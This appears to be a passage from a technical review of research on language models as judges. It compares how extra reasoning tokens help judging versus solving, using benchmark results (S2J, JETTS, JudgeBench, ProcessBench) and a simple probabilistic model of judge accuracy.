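That study also compares ways to use the judge's tokens. On ProcessBench, where a judge has to find the first mistake in a solution, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 54.5 with one pass over the whole solution. A vote over eight passes scored 60.9. Checking each step separately, with about the same compute, scored 64.8, and doing both scored 73.7. With a 32-billion-parameter judge, separate checks beat voting by only 0.8 points.

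### Giving the first attempt more room

*Think Again or Think Longer?* compares spending extra tokens on a longer solution with spending them on checking a shorter one. For the checking option, Qwen3-4B first wrote a solution of up to 4,096 tokens. In a second call, it ran at least two checks, such as substituting the answer back into the problem, and repaired the answer if a check failed. In some runs, a small classifier chose which solutions to check.

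A helpful fix turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a harmful flip does the reverse. The fixes in the table are calculated from the published accuracies and harmful flips.

| Test | Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Fixes per 1,000 | Flips per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Short attempt | 59.0% | 4,313 | – | – |
| MATH500 | Short attempt, always checked | 75.5% | 8,125 | 187 | 22 |
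| MATH500 | Short attempt, sometimes checked | 76.3% | 7,104 | 183 | 10 |
| MATH500 | Attempt of up to 8,192 tokens | 76.0% | 5,124 | – | – |
| GSM8K | Short attempt | 93.4% | 1,180 | – | – |
| GSM8K | Short attempt, always checked | 93.4% | 2,932 | 13 | 13 |
| GSM8K | Short attempt, sometimes checked | 94.5% | 1,335 | 11 | 0 |
| GSM8K | Attempt of up to 8,192 tokens | 94.5% | 1,157 | – | – |
| CommonsenseQA | Short attempt | 76.5% | 2,234 | – | – |
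| CommonsenseQA | Short attempt, always checked | 72.3% | 4,794 | 18 | 59 |

On MATH500, the longer attempt was about as accurate as selective checking and used 28% fewer tokens. On GSM8K, the higher token limit slightly reduced average token use because fewer attempts needed an extra call to extract an answer. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, checking did more harm than good. A majority vote over five attempts raised accuracy on that set to 78.4% but used 11,343 tokens per question.

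Truncation explains most of the MATH500 result. The short limit cut off 45.4% of attempts. The second call raised accuracy on those from 11.9% to 48.7%, but lowered it on finished attempts from 98.2% to 97.8%. All of the net gain came from unfinished attempts, so the "checking" call mostly did more solving. This is a good reason to set an adequate limit for the solver before adding a judge. It is much weaker evidence about judging finished solutions to hard problems, since almost every finished attempt here was already right.

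### Does a high benchmark score make a judge useful?

A developer who spends tokens on judging still has to pick a judge, and judge benchmarks are an uncertain guide. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced JETTS, which measures how much a judge improves a solver's results. In one task, the judge chooses among ten answers from the same solver, usually by comparing them in pairs. One of the ten is the solver's default answer, written by taking the most likely token at each step. A judge scores 0 if its choices are right as often as the default answers, and 1 if it finds a right answer whenever there is one. For example, if the default answers are right 60% of the time, the judge's choices 66% and perfect choices 90%, the judge scores (66 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.2.

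The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of the judge Skywork-Critic are only about 4 points apart on RewardBench. On JETTS, the larger version scored more than four times as high as the smaller one (0.177 versus 0.039). The researchers suggest that RewardBench is easier because its paired answers come from different models, which lets a judge rely on differences in style. JudgeBench pairs answers from the same model, so its scores may be a better guide to how useful a judge is.

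None of the ten judges reliably beat a majority vote on GSM8K or MATH. The few clear wins came from 70-billion-parameter judges, mostly with weaker solvers. On mathematics, judges about a tenth of the solver's size chose worse answers on average than the solver's default. On code, judges of every relative size did. Comparing every pair among ten answers also takes 45 comparisons, or 4.5 per solution. These judges had 7 to 70 billion parameters and predate most judges trained to reason, so stronger ones might do better.

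### When are verdicts worth paying for?

The judge's strength relative to the solver seems to matter more than the number of verdicts. To isolate the effect of strength, Agrawal and colleagues gave two judges the same prompt and the same candidate answers whenever a solver's four solutions disagreed. One judge was the solver itself and the other was a stronger model. The table shows how much each judge changed accuracy compared with a majority vote.

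| Judge | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | +5.0 points | +5.9 points | +3.5 points |
| The solver itself | −3.3 points | −2.3 points | −2.2 points |

The stronger judge corrected 148 wrong votes and overturned only 4 right ones. Its verdicts took between 44% and 100% as much computation as the four solutions, so the same total would have allowed a vote over about six to eight solutions, which is harder to beat. The test also included altered problems that the judge had already solved correctly while the researchers were building the set, but it still gained 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points on the original problems alone.

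Self-checking is a problem for large models too. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 judged its own solutions on seven benchmarks. It tied with majority voting on two and scored 1.4 to 3.5 points lower on the other five. Singhi and colleagues got gains from models that judged their own work, but only by using many times more computation than voting. A judge they had trained reached the same accuracy as an untrained one with up to 16 times less computation.

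Difficulty matters because a judge can improve on a vote only when the right answer is among the solutions but isn't the most common. On easy problems the vote is already right, and on the hardest ones no solution is right. Singhi and colleagues found the largest gains, up to 30% in relative terms, on the hardest level of MATH, whose problems Llama-3.1-8B could still sometimes solve. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports that a trained verifier added nothing when the majority was right. On Countdown puzzles, where the goal is to reach a target number by arithmetic, the verifier cut the error rate from 24.7% with voting to 3.1% when there were both right and wrong solutions to choose from.

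This also explains why judging becomes worthwhile at larger budgets. As a system generates more solutions, a vote settles on the solver's most common answer and stops improving, but the chance that at least one solution is right keeps rising. A good judge could therefore find the right answer to more problems that the vote gets wrong. A system can also divide the budget as it goes. In *CoBa* (2026), it repeatedly chooses whether to write another solution, request a verdict or stop, based on signs such as how much the answers so far differ.

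A system can't choose among programs or proofs by counting matching answers, because two correct ones rarely have the same text. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models such as gpt-oss-20b choose among their own programs. Comparing all pairs of 16 programs would take 120 comparisons, so their method makes only 16 to 48, concentrating on programs with similar ratings so far. With the same total number of model calls, it chose better answers than scoring each one separately, with gains of up to 10% across code and mathematics. When a system writes several programs and has no tests to run on them, it has to spend some of its budget on judging.

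## Why do judging and solving respond differently to more thinking?

A judge can check an answer by solving the problem itself and comparing the results. If it works this way, longer thinking should improve its verdicts only insofar as it helps the judge solve the problem. How much the verdicts improve depends on how accurate they are on problems the judge can solve and on problems it can't.

### A simple model of a judge

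The following model is an illustration, and real judges don't fit it exactly. Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers. Let s be the chance that it can solve the problem within its thinking budget, a its accuracy on problems it can solve, and g its accuracy on problems it can't. Then

judging accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × g

If the judge guesses when it can't solve the problem, g is 0.5. The table shows what happens when a larger budget raises s from 0.2 to 0.6.

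| Judge | Accuracy at s = 0.2 | Accuracy at s = 0.6 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on problems it can solve (a = 1) | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Right on 85% of problems it can solve (a = 0.85) | 57% | 71% | 14 points |

As a solver, the model gains 40 points in both cases. To see why the judge gains less, rewrite its accuracy as g + s × (a − g). If a and g stay the same, only the second term changes with the budget, so

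judging gain = (a − g) × solving gain

With a = 1 and g = 0.5, the judge gains half as many points as the solver, but after correction for chance, both gains are 0.40. If a is 0.85 instead, the judge's corrected gain is 0.28. The judge's gain is therefore smaller than the solver's after this correction only if a − g is below 0.5.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, derive a similar result for a judge that sees one answer at a time. They assume that the judge works out its own answer, which is right with probability c, and accepts the candidate if the two match. If there are k possible answers and the judge's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones, it accepts a right candidate with probability c and a wrong one with probability (1 − c) / (k − 1). Their measure, AUC, is the chance that the judge scores a right answer above a wrong one, counting a tie as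 half:

AUC = ½ × (1 + c − (1 − c) / (k − 1))

For open questions, where k is very large, this becomes (1 + c) / 2, the same as the simple model with a = 1 and g = 0.5. For multiple-choice questions, correcting the judge's AUC and the solver's accuracy for chance gives the same expression, (ck − 1) / (k − 1). On this corrected scale, a judge that only re-solves problems would therefore gain exactly as much from thinking as the solver does, however many options there are.

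### Problems the judge can't solve

A judge may do better than guessing on a problem it can't solve, because it might spot an arithmetic slip or recognise a fact it couldn't have recalled. Davidson and colleagues found that, on basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 at low effort supplied the right final score half the time. As a judge, it accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones, an average of 84%. Even if it judged perfectly whenever it could supply the score, it must have been right 68% of the time on the other games. Its accuracy was therefore at most 32 points higher on games whose score it could supply (a − g ≤ 0.32), so a ten-point improvement in recall would raise its judging accuracy by about three points at most.

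Davidson and colleagues also taught small open-weight models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to verify these facts before they could supply them. A model can therefore recognize a correct answer before it can recall it, so later improvements in recall have less to add to its judging.

A judge can also do worse than guessing if it tends to make the same mistakes as the solver. Suppose it solves 30% of problems, but its wrong answer matches the candidate's wrong answer 40% of the time. It then accepts 30% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, for an AUC of 45%. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) reports scores below 50% on the questions that solvers got right least often. On such questions a − g could exceed one half, so a judge that learned to solve them would gain more than the basic model predicts.

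Chen and colleagues tested their formula as an upper limit on a judge's score, since shared mistakes and random errors both lower that score. The limit held in four of five combinations of judge and test. Claude Sonnet solved 26.7% of a set of five-option research mathematics questions, which implies a limit of 54.2%. It scored 48.9% as a judge. On factual questions, the smaller Claude Haiku scored 63.4% as a judge, against a limit of 81.7%. Haiku had also written the answers it judged, so shared mistakes may explain the gap.

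The exception was Haiku on GPQA, where it scored 79.4% against a limit of 69.4%. This score compares answers to different questions, so a judge gets some credit just for recognizing easy questions. On the factual questions, comparing only answers to the same question lowered Sonnet's score from 85.5% to 73.5%. Reading a candidate's reasoning may also have helped Haiku solve problems it couldn't solve alone.

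### The solve-to-judge gap

*S2J* measures how far a falls short of 1. This shortfall is the solve-to-judge gap, the chance of misjudging a pair of answers to a problem that the model can solve:

solve-to-judge gap = P(misjudges | can solve) = 1 − a

The researchers had 12 models with about 7 or 32 billion parameters solve problems from MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA, and separately judge pairs of answers to those problems. The average gap ranged from 13.9% to 37.3%. The table covers the four models not specially trained to judge. The values of g are calculated from the published accuracies and gaps.

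| Model | MATH: solved | a | g | GPQA: solved | a | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.0% | 0.66 | 0.68 | 32.0% | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 7B model trained on R1's reasoning | 88.1% | 0.85 | 0.72 | 59.6% | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.8% | 0.75 | 0.68 | 46.1% | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 32B model trained on R1's reasoning | 91.2% | 0.93 | 0.94 | 71.7% | 0.76 | 0.42 |

Some of the gap comes from lucky guesses on the solving test. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that solves 32% of them probably guessed about 70% of its right answers. If Qwen2.5-7B judged those guessed problems by coin flip and the rest perfectly, its gap would be about 35%, compared with the measured 44.5%. For the 32B model trained on R1's reasoning, the same calculation gives a gap of only 7%, compared with the measured 24.5%. Guessing is much rarer on MATH, where answers are open-ended, yet Qwen2.5-7B still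 misjudged a third of the problems it had solved.

On MATH, both Qwen2.5 models judged about as well on problems they had failed to solve as on problems they had solved. With a − g near zero, the simple model predicts almost no benefit to judging from better solving. Yet the 32B model trained on R1's reasoning judged 93.2% of MATH pairs correctly, while Qwen2.5-32B managed 73.0%. To explain this, a and g have to change too. The full formula is

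judging gain = (old a − old g) × solving gain + new s × rise in a + (1 − new s) × rise in g

For this pair of models, the first term contributes 1.1 of the 20.2 points, the rise in a contributes 16.8, and the rise in g contributes 2.3. The reasoning model was a better judge mainly because it was far more accurate on problems that both kinds of model could usually solve. The two models also differ in training, so longer thinking may not account for the whole difference.

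The values of a are probably low because the Qwen2.5 judges often didn't solve the problem while judging. Their prompt asked for a comparison and a short explanation, which leaves little room for a solution. When the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH pairs rose from 66.8% to 94.1%. The model could compare answers with a correct one, but it usually had no reliable answer of its own to use.

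### Does solving ability predict judging ability?

Across the 12 models, average solving and judging accuracy correlate at about 0.90, calculated from the published scores. Models that scored ten points higher on solving scored about five points higher on judging, on average. The simple model predicts this slope when a = 1 and g = 0.5, although few of the measured values are close to these. Better solvers also tended to have higher values of a, which steepened the slope. Because the models are closely related, they provide fewer than 12 independent tests.

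The link between solving and judging looks much weaker on individual problems. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models answer questions and judge other models' answers to the same questions. They measured the correlation between answering a question correctly and correctly judging another model's answer to it, controlling for whether that answer was right. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of model and test, and it never reached 0.5. They conclude that the two abilities are largely independent.

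That conclusion is too strong. If a judge solves 60% of problems (s = 0.6), always judges those correctly (a = 1) and guesses on the rest with 50% accuracy (g = 0.5), the correlation between solving a problem and judging it correctly is only 0.61, even though the judge relies entirely on solving when it doesn't guess. With a = 0.85, the correlation falls to 0.38. Solving can therefore still be the main route to a right verdict when the correlation on individual problems is weak, particularly when researchers measure solving from a single attempt.

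### Making the judge solve first

If judges fail to use their ability to solve a problem, making them solve it first should help. *S2J* trains Qwen2.5-7B to write its own solution before it compares two answers. Half of the reward is for a correct solution and half is for a correct verdict. For tasks with no single right answer, such as creative writing, another model scores the solution. *S2J* also trains versions that use only one of these two rewards.

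| Training reward | Solve-to-judge gap | Accuracy on PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.3% | 56.7% |
| Right solutions only | 44.5% | 53.4% |
| Right verdicts only | 30.4% | 62.5% |
| Both | 21.1% | 65.5% |

Rewarding the model for both its solutions and its judgments cut the gap by 16.2 points. Rewarding only its solutions made it a worse judge, so writing a solution isn't enough unless the model also learns to use it when judging.

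In one of the paper's examples, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting x = 4 gives f(8) = 2, so the answer is 10. One candidate solution halved the 4 instead of doubling it and got 4 as the final answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B could solve the problem, but as a judge it accepted the halving and chose the wrong answer. After training, it worked out 10 first and chose correctly.

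Lin and colleagues got a similar effect without training, by giving each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. The correlation between solving and judging rose by about 0.35 on average. On MMLU-Pro, however, the method improved judging only for models that could answer more than half of the questions. The simple model suggests that this is because a right reference raises a, while a wrong one lowers g by leading the judge to reject right answers. If the rise in a equals the fall in g, accuracy improves only when s is above 0.5. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ on other tests.

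*Soft Reasoning* (2025) also reports that a verifier does better when it generates a solution and matches the candidates to it than when it classifies them directly. These methods should make a judge respond more to a larger budget because they widen the gap between a and g. None of the three studies varied the budget to test this prediction.

### Four explanations

Researchers have suggested several reasons why extra thinking might help a judge less than a solver. The table shows what we would expect if each were correct.

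| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| A written solution leaves less work to do | Judges do well even on problems they can't solve, and need fewer tokens |
| Training rewarded solving and not judging | Practice at judging raises a without improving solving |
| The judge follows the answer it reads | Judges accept convincing wrong answers, even to problems they can solve |
| Some criteria have no further fact to uncover | Thinking helps little with taste, policy or unfamiliar facts |

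Under the first explanation, a judge would gain less from more thinking because it has a head start. Under the second and third, it would be unable to use its solving ability. The fourth concerns the kind of question and would also apply to solvers.

### Does a written solution leave less work?

Some judges do seem to start with an advantage in mathematics. In the *S2J* results, g on MATH was between 0.68 and 0.94, so all four models judged well above chance on problems they had just failed to solve. The highest figure comes from only about 45 problems, and some of the failures may have been bad luck on problems the model could usually solve. The critiques that Meta's model wrote were a tenth as long as its solutions, which also suggests that judges start with an advantage.

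Tan and colleagues also suggest that errors in mathematics are easier to spot. All four models they tested on JudgeBench were better at judging answers to the mathematics questions than at solving them. GPT-4o solved 58.9% of the questions and judged 75.0% of the answer pairs correctly. But a judge that solved 58.9% of the questions and guessed on the rest would score between 69% and 79%, depending on how often its guess stayed the same when the answers swapped places. GPT-4o's score falls in this range, so guessing could explain the gap without any advantage from having a solution to check.

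In coding, judging two finished programs seems harder than writing one. GPT-4o solved 73.8% of the coding questions but judged 59.5% of the pairs of programs correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% and judged 64.3% correctly. A solver can write whichever program it understands best, whereas a judge has to work out what two unfamiliar programs do without running them.

Thinking may help a judge most when checking takes a lot of work. Tan and colleagues ran o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, as a judge at three effort levels.

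| JudgeBench category | Low | Medium | High | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 63.0% | 62.3% | 67.5% | 154 |
| Reasoning | 69.4% | 86.7% | 89.8% | 98 |
| Mathematics | 83.9% | 85.7% | 87.5% | 56 |
| Coding | 83.3% | 92.9% | 100% | 42 |

High effort raised accuracy by 20 points in reasoning and 17 in coding, but by less than 4 in mathematics. The categories are small, and the gain in mathematics is only two pairs. Still, accuracy at low effort was almost the same in mathematics and coding, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain why coding gained more.

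Other evidence suggests that many judges solve the problem again, even when given a solution. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge each other's answers on 12 benchmarks. On easier problems, the judges accepted more of the right answers but were not consistently better at rejecting wrong ones. A judge that re-solves problems would behave this way. When it gets a hard problem wrong, its answer usually differs from the one it is judging, so it rejects that answer whether it is right or wrong.

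Zhou and colleagues also had a language model look for mistakes in solving the problem in the judges' written reasoning. On hard problems, it found one in 39.1% of wrongful rejections. So a written solution saves a judge work only when the judge uses a quick check, such as substituting a number back into an equation. Chen and colleagues exclude such cases from their model for the same reason.

### Did training reward only solving?

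Zhang and colleagues ask whether the reasoning skills that models learn by solving problems carry over to judging. Those skills might transfer poorly if judging requires different ones.

The *S2J* results for 7B models support this. Averaged over the three tests, the model trained on R1's reasoning solved 69.6% of the problems, 19 points more than Qwen2.5-7B, but its judging accuracy was only 4 points higher, at 64.2%. On GPQA, it solved 28 points more of the problems, but its judging accuracy was 5 points lower, at 46.1%. Guessing would be expected to score 50%, so missing verdicts may partly explain the low score.

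Training this model to judge improved its judging but not its solving. RM-R1 and the 7B judge from *Reward Reasoning Model* were both trained from it. They judged 69.2% and 69.5% of the pairs correctly, about 5 points more than the original model, and solved 70.2% and 69.3% of the problems, about the same as the original.

Practice added much less at 32 billion parameters. The model trained on R1's reasoning already judged 79.4% of pairs correctly, and the corresponding trained judges reached 81.6% and 80.2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their judges' gains in mathematics and coding that problem-solving skills transfer. A lack of practice therefore seems to explain some of the low accuracy of small judges, but much less in larger models.

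It is also unclear whether training increases the benefit of thinking. In the study by Liu and colleagues, reasoning added about as many points before training as after it.

### Does the judge follow the answer it reads?

A judge reads someone else's answer before it finishes forming its own view. If the answer is wrong but convincing, the judge may accept it even when it could have solved the problem alone. The judge might then use extra thinking to elaborate on the mistake instead of finding it.

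Lin and colleagues found signs of this on MMLU-Pro. Even large models such as Llama 3.1 405B scored only around 60% when judging wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly themselves. All 11 judges also marked too many answers correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points. However, judges that were lenient in general would produce both results, whether or not they found a particular answer convincing.

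The tests by Zhou and colleagues better distinguish general leniency from persuasion, because the same judge read answers from solvers of different strengths. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. A judge that was equally lenient towards all solvers would have rejected similar shares. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker solvers contradict themselves and make other surface errors more often, while stronger ones carry an early mistake through a consistent argument. The two Qwen models may also share mistakes, which would make the judge more likely to accept Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions even if they weren't persuasive.

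The accuracy of stronger judges seems to depend less on which model wrote the answer. Laddha and colleagues report that their best judges stayed accurate on solutions from both a strong and a weak student model, while the accuracy of weaker judges differed more between the two.

The best test is to change what the judge reads. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) describes graders that marked physics answers after being given no solution, a correct solution, or a deliberately false one. Their average error was about 4–12% of the available marks with no solution or a correct one. With the false solution, it was 29–60%, and the graders sometimes gave correct answers almost no marks. Graders that could mark well unaided still followed the false solution, which shows that text in the prompt can override a judge's own ability. However, a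 grader has more reason to trust a reference solution than a student's answer.

Hiding the candidate's reasoning has had mixed effects. In the experiment by Tu and colleagues described earlier, seeing the reasoning misled Qwen3-8B on factual questions but helped Claude Sonnet 4.5. So this explanation applies mainly to weaker judges, since the reasoning can give a stronger judge something useful to check.

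There is no consistent sign that more thinking makes judges more accepting. In Davidson and colleagues' tests on recalled facts, higher effort shifted the GPT-5.4 models toward accepting statements and the Gemini 3 models toward rejecting them. To find out whether more thinking strengthens or weakens the influence of a candidate's reasoning on the judge, researchers would have to vary the judge's thinking budget both with that reasoning visible and with it hidden.

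### Is there anything left to work out?

With more thinking, a judge can work out the consequences of what it already knows, but it can't determine which of two poems people will prefer. Davidson and colleagues draw a similar distinction between three kinds of judging task. Factual tasks depend on whether the model learned a fact, computational tasks require working something out, and aesthetic tasks depend on a quality that is hard to measure objectively. More thinking should help most with computational tasks.

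*S2J* is a useful test because it added one kind of training data at a time. PPE Preference measures how often a judge agrees with people's choices between chatbot answers.

| Training data | Solve-to-judge gap | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 56.7% | 60.4% |
| Mathematics | 20.9% | 62.8% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics and knowledge | 21.0% | 63.1% | 59.8% |
| Mathematics, knowledge and human preferences | 21.1% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

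Training on mathematics taught the judge to use its problem-solving ability, but made it worse at predicting people's preferences. It surpassed its original score on preferences only after training on examples of them. Similarly, the 7B model trained on R1's reasoning was much better at solving problems than Qwen2.5-7B, but agreed with people's choices slightly less often (59.8% against 60.4%).

The o3-mini results on JudgeBench fit this explanation too, since high effort added about 20 points on reasoning and less than 5 on knowledge. But a broad label such as "chat" does not reliably predict how much thinking will help. Thinking helped Qwen3-4B almost as much on hard chat as on mathematics and code, perhaps because careful reading can resolve a trick question.

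When a question leaves nothing to work out, more thinking can do little for solvers as well as judges, as the tests on old lottery numbers and closing prices showed. This limit therefore can't explain a difference between solving and judging on the same questions. It can make judges look worse when the two are compared on different questions, because competition mathematics consists entirely of problems to work out, while most judge benchmarks also include questions of safety, knowledge and taste.
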